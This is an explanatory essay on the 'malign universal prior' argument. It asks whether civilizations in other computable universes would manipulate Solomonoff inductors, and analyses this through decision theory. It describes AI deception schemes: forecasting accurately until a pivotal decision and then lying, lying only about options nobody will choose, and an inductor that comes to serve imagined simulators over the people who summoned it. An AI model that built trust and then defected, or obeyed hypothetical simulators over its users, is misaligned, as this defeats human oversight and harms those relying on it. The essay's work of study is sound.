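# Why civilizations in other computable universes would bother to influence Solomonoff inductors

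## Solomonoff induction and the claim that distant civilizations would manipulate it

Solomonoff induction is an idealized mathematical method for predicting what comes next in any string of observations. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published it in 1964. The method is to consider every computer program that could have produced the observations, give short programs far more weight than long ones, and average what they print next. No computer can fully carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and there is no general way to determine which of them will ever print anything more. Theorists use Solomonoff induction as a standard for practical methods and as a model of how an ideally thorough reasoner would weigh hypotheses.

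In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that Solomonoff induction is vulnerable to manipulation from other universes. Some short programs compute whole universes, and some of those universes contain intelligent life. Some of that life might arrange its own world to influence the predictions of anyone in another universe who uses Solomonoff induction. The debate since then has taken place mostly in forum posts. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten of them from 2018 to 2025. The argument requires these beings to have a reason to influence such predictions, and that reason is far from obvious.

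### The prior and its formula

Take a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and write its programs in bits. For a string x of observations, the Solomonoff prior (also called the universal prior) is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the program would no longer print x if bits were cut off its end, so padded copies of the same program do not count twice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives an easier way to read the formula: M(x) is the probability that a program's output starts with x if each of its bits is chosen by a coin flip. A particular 20-bit program turns up with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Programs that never halt also count if their output starts with x.

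After seeing a string x, a Solomonoff inductor predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability M(x followed by 0) / M(x). *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) states this rule in current notation. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, forecasts the fifth bit of a string that starts 0101 by comparing M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose for simplicity that only two programs fit 0101. A 12-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 16-bit program prints 0101 and then ones forever. Their weights are 2⁻¹² and 2⁻¹⁶, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the forecast is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94%. If the fifth bit turns out to be 1, the first program no longer fits, and only the second affects later forecasts. The real sum has infinitely many terms, but the calculation works the same way.

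Whoever or whatever predicts like this, or reasons about what such a prediction would be, is an inductor.

### Bits, odds and run time

Each program either matches the observations or doesn't, so new data removes programs from the sum without changing the relative weights of those that remain. A program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, and that ratio stays the same as long as both match the data. With a 20-bit difference, the ratio is about a million.

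Probabilities can also be expressed as bits of program length. Suppose a program computes a universe in which some event depends on further random bits, and only one run in 1,000 gives the output in question. That output's weight falls by a factor of 1,000, as though the program were about 10 bits longer. In general, an event of probability p reduces the weight as much as adding log₂(1/p) bits to the program.

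The formula penalizes a program's length but not the number of steps it runs. As Xu points out, this makes simplicity unintuitive, because a program that repeats an operation a huge number of times can be shorter than one that repeats it less often, if the huge number is easier to write down. For example, ten to the hundredth power takes a few symbols to write, while an arbitrary forty-digit number takes forty digits. Simulating the entire universe from its beginning may likewise take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because the universe started out in a simpler state than the Earth is in. A program can therefore run a universe long enough for life to evolve, learn physics and reason about Solomonoff induction, and the long run adds only the few bits needed to specify when to start reading.

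Program length depends on the choice of machine. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complicated, someone could build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They set such machines aside as unnatural but concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Between two reasonable machines, the length of the shortest program for a string differs by at most the length of a program that translates one machine's code into the other's. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that there is no universal prior, because any prior expresses inductive assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. In much of the theory, the difference in length between machines hardly matters because enough data makes its effect negligible, but it matters a great deal to Christiano's argument, which depends on whether one program is a few dozen bits shorter than another.

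### The intended model and its rivals

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how people might come to rely on an inductor. They feed it bits from a sensor and have it predict the next ones, which a human in a sealed room will produce after a year of thought. They then act on the prediction instead of waiting a year.

The inductor's users hope to be relying on the intended model, a program that computes the inductor's own world and reads off the sensor. The physics may be short to describe, but the program needs more bits to specify the output channel, which is the rule for reading bits out of the universe it computes. Because the laws of nature don't single out the sensor, this rule has to locate one device on one planet at the right date and specify how its physical states translate into zeros and ones.

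Xu lists four programs that might predict what a person types next. The first simulates the person and the immediate surroundings, the second the whole Earth, and the third the whole universe from the start. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and prints what the person types in their simulation. Solomonoff induction weights programs only by length, so the fourth program's roundabout method doesn't count against it. That program can be short if the other universe has simpler physics than ours and its inhabitants find the typist, because it then doesn't need to describe the typist.

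Xu roughly estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule takes about 4 bytes in the most compact programming language Xu considers, a starting pattern takes 8, and an instruction to sample some cell at long intervals takes 2. Xu rounds the total up to about 16 bytes and gives a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody has shown that an 8-by-8 block of cells can grow into intelligent life. Xu compares the total with the observations an inductor would hold by the time it made an important decision, which would come to at least a million bytes. The roundabout program's advantage is smaller than this difference, because it must still single out this inductor from all the ones its inhabitants might imitate. It saves bits only because the inhabitants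 would ignore the countless data streams that nobody uses for anything.

### Christiano's argument in steps

1. Short programs compute lawful universes, and some of these are hospitable to life.
2. Agents with preferences appear in them and spread until they control much of what happens. Christiano calls them consequentialists; a group of them is a civilization.
3. A few more bits specify an output channel that the civilization can control. Once it understands its own physics, it can work out which ways of reading bits from its universe are simplest, and write there. In the Game of Life it might choose cells close to the ones that were alive at the start.
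4. Some civilizations want to change the forecasts of inductors in other universes, and want it enough to do the work. A civilization that acts on this wish is a manipulator.
5. The manipulator searches the universes it cares about for places where someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision. It favours users whose version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the manipulator's own universe. It picks one such place at random, with more important places likelier to come up, and writes on its channel the bits that it expects the inductor there to observe. A program that reads this channel now fits the inductor's data, and if it is shorter than the intended model it ends up with most of the weight.
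6. When the important decision comes, the manipulator writes the bit that suits its own ends. The forecast shifts, and the inductor acts on it.

The search in step 5 follows a passage in Christiano's post. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist quotes that passage in full in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024).

Solomonoff induction's strong guarantees of accuracy don't rule out step 6. The bound that Rathmanner and Hutter give limits the inductor's total error over all time, in proportion to the complexity of the true environment. It doesn't determine which forecasts go wrong, and a manipulator may need only one wrong forecast. But a false forecast ends the manipulator's influence through that channel, because the program that reads the channel drops out of the sum permanently once the sensor shows something other than what the manipulator wrote.

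Another objection is that a program which predicts correctly for a while and then lies must be longer than one which simply predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program describes a universe and a channel, and the inhabitants decide for themselves to be accurate first and deceive later, so the lie doesn't have to be written into the program. This answers the objection but makes the argument depend heavily on step 4, because the motive adds no length to the program only if it arises by itself. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, makes the same kind of point about intelligence: if the program had to specify its intelligent beings instead of letting them evolve, a program that pointed straight at the inductor and left the beings out would be shorter.

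If only some civilizations have a motive to manipulate the inductor, the manipulator's weight in the prior falls proportionally. Suppose a manipulator that is certain to act has 1,024 times the intended model's weight, a lead of 10 bits. It then holds 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%, of their combined weight and in effect dictates the forecast. If only one in 1,000 such civilizations acts, the odds drop to roughly even.

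### Why the motive is puzzling

If every step except step 4 holds, then simple universes contain life, that life can find and control a channel, and the program that reads the channel would outweigh the intended model. The remaining question is whether anyone there would bother to influence the inductor.

The civilization can influence an inductor through the bits that the program prints, but nothing the inductor does affects the universe that the program computes. The civilization therefore cannot observe inductors. It can only infer, by calculation, that they exist somewhere and what they are likely to see. It never learns whether it changed a forecast or whether the resulting decision was the one it wanted. Nobody even needs to run the program, since an inductor may just reason about what the program would print.

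The civilization would have to use its own computing power to simulate other universes in some detail before choosing its bits. Xu concedes that it could use that computing power for things it values instead, and so might decide against the project. Xu responds that the amount needed is mostly fixed, while there are many universes the civilization could influence.

Wyeth and Xu differ on how much of an obstacle this is. Wyeth retells the argument with a universe called Predictoria, where someone relies on the prior, and another called Adversaria, whose inhabitants interfere. For the argument to work, Wyeth writes, Adversaria's inhabitants must, among other things, care very much about influencing universes they cannot touch. Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. Xu considers the requirement easy to meet, because the argument needs little more than the existence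 of an interested civilization, and there is probably at least one even if most are uninterested.

An infinite list of programs can easily include a civilization willing to manipulate the inductor, but that civilization's influence depends on the weight of its program, and longer programs get less weight. A single willing civilization whose program is 100 bits longer than the intended model would not noticeably change the predictions. For the argument to work, willingness must be reasonably common among the civilizations with short programs, or the willing civilizations' programs must be enough shorter than the intended model to make up for their rarity.

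### Questions to put to any imagined civilization

Whether a civilization would bother to influence a Solomonoff inductor depends on nine questions, which are best taken in order. A definite no to an early question, such as whether the civilization's act has any connection to the forecast, makes the remaining questions unnecessary. The resources required and the competition mostly affect how much effort the project deserves.

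1. What would the civilization gain if the forecast moved its way?
2. Is the forecast connected to what the civilization does, and is the connection physical, logical or of some weaker kind?
3. If the inductor resolves to ignore manipulators, does the gain disappear?
4. Do the civilization's values give any weight to what happens in other universes?
5. Could it know enough about inductors, their data and its own output channel to choose the right bits? An objection of nostalgebraist's belongs here: the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can exactly simulate a person who uses it.
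6. What does the project cost, compared with what the same resources would buy at home?
7. How many other manipulators are after the same forecast, and do they want the same thing?
8. Does the civilization have a better way to get what it wants from other universes, such as a bargain with their inhabitants?
9. Given all this, what share of the civilizations with short programs would act, and is the cost of that share in bits smaller than their lead over the intended model?

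## What a civilization could gain by shifting a forecast

A civilization in another universe can directly change only the probabilities an inductor assigns, for example by raising the probability of some bit from 5% to 95%. It gains from this only if the inductor or the people who rely on it act differently as a result. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu describes the aim as access to resources in other universes. Because the civilization can't bring those resources home, it can only get someone who is already there to use them as it would like.

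A shifted probability can change a decision in two ways. The inductor's users may trust a false forecast, or the inductor may come to believe it is in a simulation and act to please whoever runs it or avoid their punishment.

### Earning trust and then giving a false forecast

Christiano's argument mainly follows the first route, in which the manipulator predicts accurately until an important decision comes. In 2016 he suspected that some civilizations would keep predicting accurately forever, but that most would have their own aims and would eventually use their position to pursue them.

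Xu offers "what program should be written and executed next?" as an admittedly contrived example of a decision worth manipulating. Suppose a company has an inductor predict, bit by bit, the software that its engineers would write over the next year, and runs the result at once. The inductor adds each predicted bit to the string before predicting the next, so no real observation interrupts the manipulator before the program is complete. A manipulator with 99.9% of the weight in effect chooses the software. Xu points out that the civilization could use this to write its own members into existence. It would then have an agent inside the inductor's world that can see what is happening and correct its own mistakes, which the civilization itself can never do.

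Xu's other example, which comes from Christiano, has higher stakes. If humanity were desperate, it might use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, and let that function control the entire future. People might define a good outcome as one that a particular person would approve of after a thousand years of reflection, and use the prior to predict what that person would conclude. Xu expects that the resulting function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. A civilization in that universe would then gain influence over everything that a machine guided by the function ever did. Engineers may notice faulty software and shut it down, but a machine that maximizes a utility function has no reason to look for a mistake in the function, because it evaluates everything by that same function.

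The gain might also compound. A civilization that has taken over another universe could use it to influence more inductors, and through them take over more universes. Xu thinks this effect "might be quite strong, or might amount to nothing". It could amount to nothing because a captured universe may add little to the manipulator's total weight. If the captured universe's program is 20 bits longer than that of the manipulator's own universe, it has only about a millionth of the weight.

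### Acting on behalf of the simulators

The second route depends largely on the inductor's reasoning about who might be simulating it. Wyeth describes it using the two universes from his retelling of the argument, Adversaria and Predictoria. The inhabitants of Adversaria run many simulations of simple universes, each from the point of view of someone who makes important decisions, and intervene right after those decisions. In Predictoria, someone relies on the universal prior, so the inhabitants have to consider that they might be in one of the simulations. If they can guess what the "simulation lords" would disapprove of and punish, they may avoid doing it.

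The intervention has to come late because a simulation that departed from the real Predictoria any earlier would no longer match what the real inductor has observed. But the threat can change the inductor's choices before anything unusual happens. When the inductor compares two options, the programs that compute Adversaria output ordinary events after one option and a disaster after the other. If those programs have most of the weight, the inductor predicts a disaster after the second option and avoids it.

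Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose reply Wyeth quotes, estimates how much weight such simulations could have. He assumes that both universes have the same laws of physics and that Adversaria can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria. A program that describes the real Predictoria needs the laws, the starting conditions of its universe and a pointer to the planet. A program that describes one simulation needs the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to that simulation. If these descriptions are about equally long, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and together they outweigh it by a trillion to one. Even if only one in 1,000 civilizations like Predictoria went on to build the simulations, the odds would be a billion to one.

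This depends heavily on how the pointers work. If a pointer gives a location in space and time, and the two universes are about the same size, then finding one simulation may take no more bits than finding the real planet. If the program instead has to find the whole set of simulations and then pick one by number, choosing among a trillion adds about 40 bits to each description, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion of them.

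Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the second route with a story in a review of Xu's post. You wake up with no memories, in a chalk circle surrounded by people in robes. Their leader, El'Azar, explains that the wizards of Bayaria spent thirty years on a spell to summon you, because creatures from an abyss are about to break into their world. You feel a great desire to help whoever summoned you. You are far more intelligent than the wizards, and you soon understand their universe well enough that repairing it looks easy.

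You still wonder why you are the Holy One instead of El'Azar, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. To find out, you develop what Kosoy calls metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want. You discover that many civilizations would want to simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. They would encode the simulation in the simplest parts of their universe that they can control, so that the Holy One would conclude that it was in a simulation. This explains why you are the Holy One, though it explains Bayaria's physics no better than the ordinary account does. You decide that the simulators are the ones who really summoned you, and you set out to give them what they want.

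Kosoy also gives an alternative ending, in which you estimate how the simulators will alter the simulation in future so that it departs from the apparent laws of nature. This is close to the first route because your forecast changes. In the main ending, the simulators instead take over your goal of helping whoever summoned you, because you come to believe that they summoned you.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) describes the same weakness in a proposed AI design. The AI is meant to work out what its programmers really wanted, and the design identifies the programmers as the cause of the keystrokes the AI receives. A distant superintelligence that simulates many copies of the AI can make itself the most probable cause of those keystrokes. Yudkowsky considers this worthwhile if the superintelligence gains control of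 the AI's future light cone (everything the AI could ever affect) and the simulations use far fewer resources than it gains. It would do better still if the AI expected the simulations and nobody had to run them. The general idea is older than Christiano's post, since *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the use of simulation arguments to influence an AI back to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007.

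An inductor that believes in the simulators may still not serve them. Another commenter under Xu's post objected to Kosoy that people don't behave like the Holy One, and was confident that no metacosmological argument could provide a motive to stab family members. Kosoy asked the commenter to imagine being highly confident that the simulators would send the whole family to heaven if the stabbing happened and to hell if it didn't. The commenter found it hard to imagine having more than 95% confidence in any argument of this kind. Kosoy expects an AI like the Holy One to be much more confident than that, because the simulation hypothesis explains many bits of its observations that the true hypothesis leaves unexplained. The two seem to be describing different reasoners. Someone who doubts metacosmology as a whole could disregard the simulators for that reason, but an inductor that only compares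 program lengths has no way to take such a doubt into account.

The second route therefore works only on an inductor that has goals. A device that only reports probabilities can mislead its users, but it has no goals for simulators to take over or threaten. An agent with goals is open to both routes, and it is also more useful to a manipulator. On the first route, the manipulator has to work out which false bits will lead to the result it wants. On the second, the inductor uses its own intelligence to please the simulators, as long as it keeps believing in them and giving in. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, argues that people who study metacosmology would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail by potential simulators.

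### Which decisions are worth targeting

In the passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Christiano has the civilization multiply each decision's importance by the weight the civilization's program gets in the version of the prior used for that decision. Suppose one decision is worth 100 units to the civilization, and that decision's version of the prior gives the program a thousandth of the weight. A second decision is worth only 1 unit, but its version gives the program a fifth of the weight. The products are 0.1 and 0.2, so the second decision gets twice the attention.

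Xu guesses that perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits a given civilization, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. A civilization that targets only the important decisions in those universes can give each one a billion to a trillion times more weight, which is worth 30 to 40 bits of program length. Xu is unsure of the first figure and calls the second conservative. Neither figure is based on data, but saving even half that many bits could decide whether the manipulator's program beats the intended model.

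Unimportant decisions might attract a different kind of civilization that wants to predict well for its own sake. Xu isn't sure whether that would do any harm. One possible harm is that such a civilization would want to make our universe more predictable.

A civilization gains nothing by influencing the prior where nobody acts on it, and no one can compute it exactly. Nostalgebraist adds that people who need answers in practice would favour fast programs, while a program that has to run a whole universe before printing anything useful is extremely slow. Kosoy, in her review, argues instead that there are many targets, because the details of Solomonoff induction matter little. She thinks the danger threatens any reasoner that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations and is intelligent enough to work out metacosmology. Matolcsi (2024), in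 *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks that Solomonoff induction isn't essential, and starts with how an oracle, a machine that answers questions, gets manipulated. If they are right, a civilization could hope to influence many kinds of powerful reasoners, and could gain much more than the number of literal Solomonoff inductors would suggest.

### Decisions without feedback

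John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argued in another review of Xu's post that a manipulator has nothing to gain once the inductor has enough data. In the long run, Solomonoff induction predicts at least as well as any computable method in any computable world. If a manipulator's program departs from the best available forecast, it loses weight to one that doesn't. Targeting a few inductors where its program is especially short doesn't help the manipulator, because the guarantee covers those inductors too. Wentworth concluded that users will be safe if they give the inductor enough data before using it, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

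Wentworth then pointed out that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, and that a world isn't computable if it contains a Solomonoff inductor or depends on the inductor's output. Self-fulfilling forecasts are one result. Suppose an inductor forecasts that a bank will fail, the depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The manipulator behind the forecast has got what it wanted, and its program still matches the data. Wentworth inferred that the problem lies in how an inductor deals with a world that it is part of, and he expected that a good general solution would also remove the manipulators.

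Christiano replied that a manipulator only needs there to be important decisions on which users can't get feedback, and to be able to recognize them. It can build an honest record everywhere else, so a large amount of earlier data doesn't help. He agreed that manipulation wouldn't matter if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe. He didn't see how Wentworth's general solution would remove the problem, because someone who estimates the prior by mathematical reasoning would be vulnerable in a similar way even in a computable universe.

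Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback but interpreted it differently. He thought the key question was whether users can tell which decision is correct. If they can, they can build training data for any class of decisions a manipulator could recognize and remove the manipulator's influence in advance, which makes catastrophes a side issue. Christiano answered that users must also find the right cases to train on. If they can't find those beforehand, the first real case may kill them, even if they would have known the correct answer when asked.

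Christiano has the better argument on this point, since a single mistake about which program to run may be enough. But he also wrote in the same exchange that manipulation of the prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents it reasons about, and he thinks people should avoid that situation for other reasons.

Users can also make a decision less attractive to manipulators by acting only when the programs with substantial weight agree. But Christiano pointed out that if users require agreement from programs holding 99.9999999% of the weight, a manipulator with more than that share can meet the threshold even if the intended model disagrees. The defence therefore works only if the intended model is within about 30 bits of the manipulator.

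### Why using influence uses it up

When the users see the true bit, a manipulator loses every channel on which it wrote the false one. It could limit the loss by writing the false bit on channels that carry only half of its weight, which would put the forecast at about 50%. Each such forecast halves the manipulator's odds against the intended model, so a manipulator that started with a 10-bit lead, or odds of 1,024 to 1, would be at even odds after ten.

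Smaller distortions put less of a manipulator's weight at risk but also achieve less. A manipulator that risks 1% of its weight each time can do this about 690 times before its 10-bit lead is gone, but each attempt moves the forecast by at most one percentage point, which is enough to change few decisions. Between attempts it has to keep copying the data accurately, which takes work and gains it nothing. A civilization would therefore gain little from regular small distortions. It does better to wait for a decision so important that losing all its weight afterwards hardly matters, such as the choice of a utility function for the entire future.

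Some false forecasts carry no penalty because no observation ever tests them. A commenter under Wyeth's post pointed out that a program with goals could lie only about options that are unlikely to be chosen. If an inductor advises on two options and the manipulator prefers the first, it can forecast disaster for the second. Nobody then takes the second option, so the false forecast is never exposed. The manipulator can repeat this for as long as its forecasts about the chosen options are accurate. An inductor that compares plans is therefore a better target than one that forecasts a single stream of events.

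Simulations used to make threats lose weight more slowly. Each time Predictoria makes an important decision and nothing strange follows, it can rule out the simulations in which Adversaria would have intervened at that moment. Wei Dai answers that Adversaria can stop those simulations and use the computing power to start new ones, which match everything the real Predictoria has seen so far. The simulations' combined weight then needn't fall over time.

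Wyeth replies that a full description of such a simulation must also specify when the intervention comes, and that only a few moments have short descriptions. At most 1,023 moments can have a description shorter than 10 bits, whether a universe has lasted for a million moments or a trillion. Moments with short descriptions therefore become rarer as a universe ages, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But the descriptions lengthen very slowly, so Wyeth accepts that fear of Adversaria could affect Predictoria's decisions for many years, particularly the important ones.

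## Whether the influence is causal, logical or acausal

These gains are worth working for only if the inductor's forecast would be different had the civilization done nothing. No signal passes between the two universes, so any connection must be through the prior, which depends partly on the bits the civilization writes. If the inductor's forecasts follow the prior closely, they also depend on what the civilization does.

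How closely an inductor's predictions follow the Solomonoff prior depends on how the inductor gets access to it. One commenter on nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* thought that this decides the whole question. Anyone who claims that a civilization could influence users of the prior should explain how those users get access to an uncomputable object and, if they only approximate it, what approximation they use.

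Causal influence means that the civilization's act physically brings about the inductor's forecast. Logical influence means that the forecast depends on what the civilization's decision procedure outputs, although no physical path connects the two. Someone reasons acausally when they choose an act for what it implies about places it can't physically affect, and philosophers disagree about whether that is ever sensible.

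### Three ways to consult the prior

An inductor with enough computing power could run the programs and look at what they print. Another commenter under nostalgebraist's post describes running the first N programs for N steps each, adding up the weights of their outputs, then repeating with a larger N. The totals approach the prior from below. The civilization has no influence until N is large enough for its program to print something, at which point the inductor reads whatever the civilization wrote.

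In a third commenter's comic example, our universe has a centre, and we send a rocket there with a plaque saying that the answer to all questions is Spongebob. Aliens in another universe simulate ours, check what is at its centre at time step 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and find the plaque. They search the rest of the simulation for the reference and end up watching the cartoon. The simulated plaque inside the aliens' computer is an ordinary physical cause of what they watch.

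Theorists also imagine oracles, devices that return the right answers to uncomputable questions. One commenter imagines an app that appears on a phone, accepts any file and instantly gives the next bit according to the file's shortest description. Christiano mentions reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

Christiano's own argument was about something weaker. In the discussion below researcher Michael Cohen's critique of the 2016 post, Christiano explained that nobody runs all the programs. He was thinking of systems that reason abstractly about the prior and act on their best guess about what it implies. Such a system reasons about the civilization without simulating it, as a historian might work out what a general would have done with more troops.

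Kosoy understands the argument in the same way. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano said that an inductor which finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources badly. Kosoy replied that the inductor uses metacosmology to infer what the attackers would do, without running them, so it needn't waste anything. Wyeth lists Predictoria's ability to reason about Adversaria among the argument's requirements, but he expects this reasoning to be hard and necessarily approximate.

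Whether anyone runs the program also affects what the civilization has to fear. Cohen argued that its inhabitants would think they existed only because someone was using their world for predictions, and that the simulation would end as soon as their output was wrong. Most of them would then vote against giving a false forecast, because it would be suicide. If the inductor only imagines them, as Christiano has it, there is no simulation to switch off, but their act also can't cause the forecast, because no computer is running their world.

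Christiano then described an intermediate case. The inductor reasons abstractly about most of the civilization's history but simulates the early part, or some individuals or algorithms from it, to check whether such civilizations do commit to influencing the prior. It then uses the results in its estimate. He thought this was in some sense the most robust version of the argument, because it gives the civilization an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment.

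### Newcomb's problem and the main decision theories

Philosophers usually discuss influence without a physical path using Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the transparent one behind. She has already left, and the agent must decide whether to take both boxes or only the opaque one.

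Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains, and recommends taking only that box. Someone who does so will find it full 99% of the time, for an average of $990,000, while someone who takes both gets $11,000 on average. According to *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024), both theories recommend the act with the best distribution over outcomes, but the causal theory holds fixed whatever is outside the agent's control.

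An agent that follows functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also takes one box, but for a different reason. It asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, wherever that procedure has an effect. The predictor's model of the agent runs the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, and one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will show the same answer for that sum, although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it makes an influence logical.

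A second puzzle separates the functional theory from the evidential one. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. A simple evidential theory recommends not smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. The functional theory, like the causal theory, allows smoking. Under the functional theory, the lesion contains no model of anyone's decision, so the correlation is no more relevant than the fact that two calculators in different cities both happen to be pink.

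Updateless decision theory is closely related to the functional theory. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* credits the theory to Wei Dai and defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by the agent's beliefs before it observes anything. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. The functional theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also compares whole policies, so the two theories usually recommend the same actions.

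None of these theories has won general acceptance. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent and the agent can see the million. People who take one box end up richer, but on this view that only shows that the predictor rewards irrational behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the choice she predicts, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Philosophers were still debating this in 2026, in *When to take one box, when to take two*.

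### Controlling a mathematical object

A civilization may be able to influence the universal prior even though the prior is a mathematical object whose values, like the digits of pi, don't change. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains how an agent can control something whose value is already fixed.

Nesov writes Newcomb's problem as a short program that takes no input and prints the agent's winnings. One part of the program works out the agent's choice. Another part does the predictor's work and always gives the same answer as the agent, even if its code looks completely different. Because the program has no input, its code fully determines what it prints. The agent doesn't know what the program will print, but it can prove that if it takes one box the program prints 1,000,000, and if it takes both the program prints 1,000. So it takes one box, and the program prints 1,000,000.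 One of the two conditionals described something that could never happen, but the agent couldn't tell which one until it had decided.

The same reasoning applies to the prior. Suppose a 50-bit program computes the civilization's universe, prints a string x that matches the inductor's data, and then prints whichever bit the civilization writes next. The civilization can prove that its program adds 2⁻⁵⁰ to the weight of x followed by 1 if it writes 1, and to the weight of x followed by 0 if it writes 0. The civilization's decision is therefore one of the many mathematical facts that determine the prior's value, even though that value never changes.

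This kind of control doesn't let the civilization make its program shorter or affect what unrelated programs print. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where he first described the updateless theory, Wei Dai considers an agent with preferences about all of mathematics. The agent could improve only the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about or at least form intuitions about.

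Controlling a term in the prior also achieves nothing by itself. It can become useful to a civilization because the inductor's behavior depends on that term. Similarly, someone who closes one eye changes whether they have an odd or even number of eyes open, but few people would call that an achievement. If a lamp lights up whenever the number is odd, however, they can turn it on by closing one eye.

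### What each theory recommends

The table assumes that the civilization cares about the inductor's universe and would happily pay for a certain shift in the forecast.

| How the inductor consults the prior | Causal theory | Evidential theory | Functional or updateless theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the programs | Act only if the chance of being inside the inductor's computer is high enough, because only there does the act cause the forecast | Act, because acting is almost conclusive evidence that the forecast shifts | Act, because the inductor's computer carries out the civilization's own decision procedure |
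| Estimates what civilizations do | Don't act, because the act can't change the estimate | Act if doing so is strong enough evidence of a high estimate | Act if the estimate depends strongly enough on the civilization's decision procedure, and ignore any other correlation |
| Simulates early history to check for commitments | Commit early, because the civilization may be inside the simulation, and make the commitment impossible to undo | Commit and carry it out, because both are good news about the inductor's conclusion | Commit and carry it out, because the inductor's conclusion depends on the whole policy |

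Under causal decision theory, a civilization has a reason to influence an inductor that runs the programs only if its own world is a computation in the inductor's machine, and it can't tell whether that is so. If it is, writing on the channel causes the forecast, but if its world exists independently, its act has no effect on the copy in the machine. A civilization that gives a 10% chance to being inside the machine would therefore count a tenth of the gain. If the inductor instead uses an oracle that returns answers without running anything, the civilization has no causal reason to act, even though the oracle's answers would match its act perfectly.

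If an inductor only estimates what a civilization does, a civilization that follows causal decision theory reasons like someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Doing nothing saves resources whatever the estimate is. Christiano mainly had this case in mind, so his argument works only if the civilizations reject causal decision theory or the inductor also checks for commitments.

The check restores a causal reason because the people making the commitment may be the simulated ones. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent would gladly bind itself to take one box if it could do so before the predictor made her prediction, because the commitment would then cause the prediction. Nothing that happens in the original civilization comes before the prediction in this sense, since the two universes share no clock and the inductor never examines that civilization.

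Suppose a convincing commitment would bring the civilization 20 units of value, and keeping it would lose 1. The simulation stops before anyone has to keep the commitment, so an early civilization gains 20 units if it is inside the simulation and loses 1 if it isn't. If p is the chance of being inside, committing is worthwhile when 20p is more than 1 − p, or when p is above about 5%.

Later generations can work out that they are outside the simulation because they live after the period the inductor would have simulated. Under causal decision theory, they should then abandon the project and keep the 1 unit. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same difficulty in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. A causal agent knows it will see no reason to pay once it reaches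 the city. It can't honestly promise the money, so the driver leaves it in the desert.

An inductor that predicts as well as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker would ignore a commitment that later generations will want to break. A causal civilization would therefore have to build machinery that its descendants can't turn off. A functional or updateless civilization doesn't need such machinery because its descendants would carry out the policy anyway. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes this behaviour as cooperation with one's past self. It argues that this framing gives exactly the same recommendations as the original theory and makes them easier to accept.

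Evidential decision theory does better here than in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. There, an evidential agent who has reached the city also refuses to pay, because it already knows it is safe and paying would only leave it with less money. The civilization, however, never learns what the inductor concluded, so for its later generations, carrying out the commitment is still evidence that the inductor judged civilizations like theirs to be reliable. Evidential decision theory therefore still recommends carrying it out.

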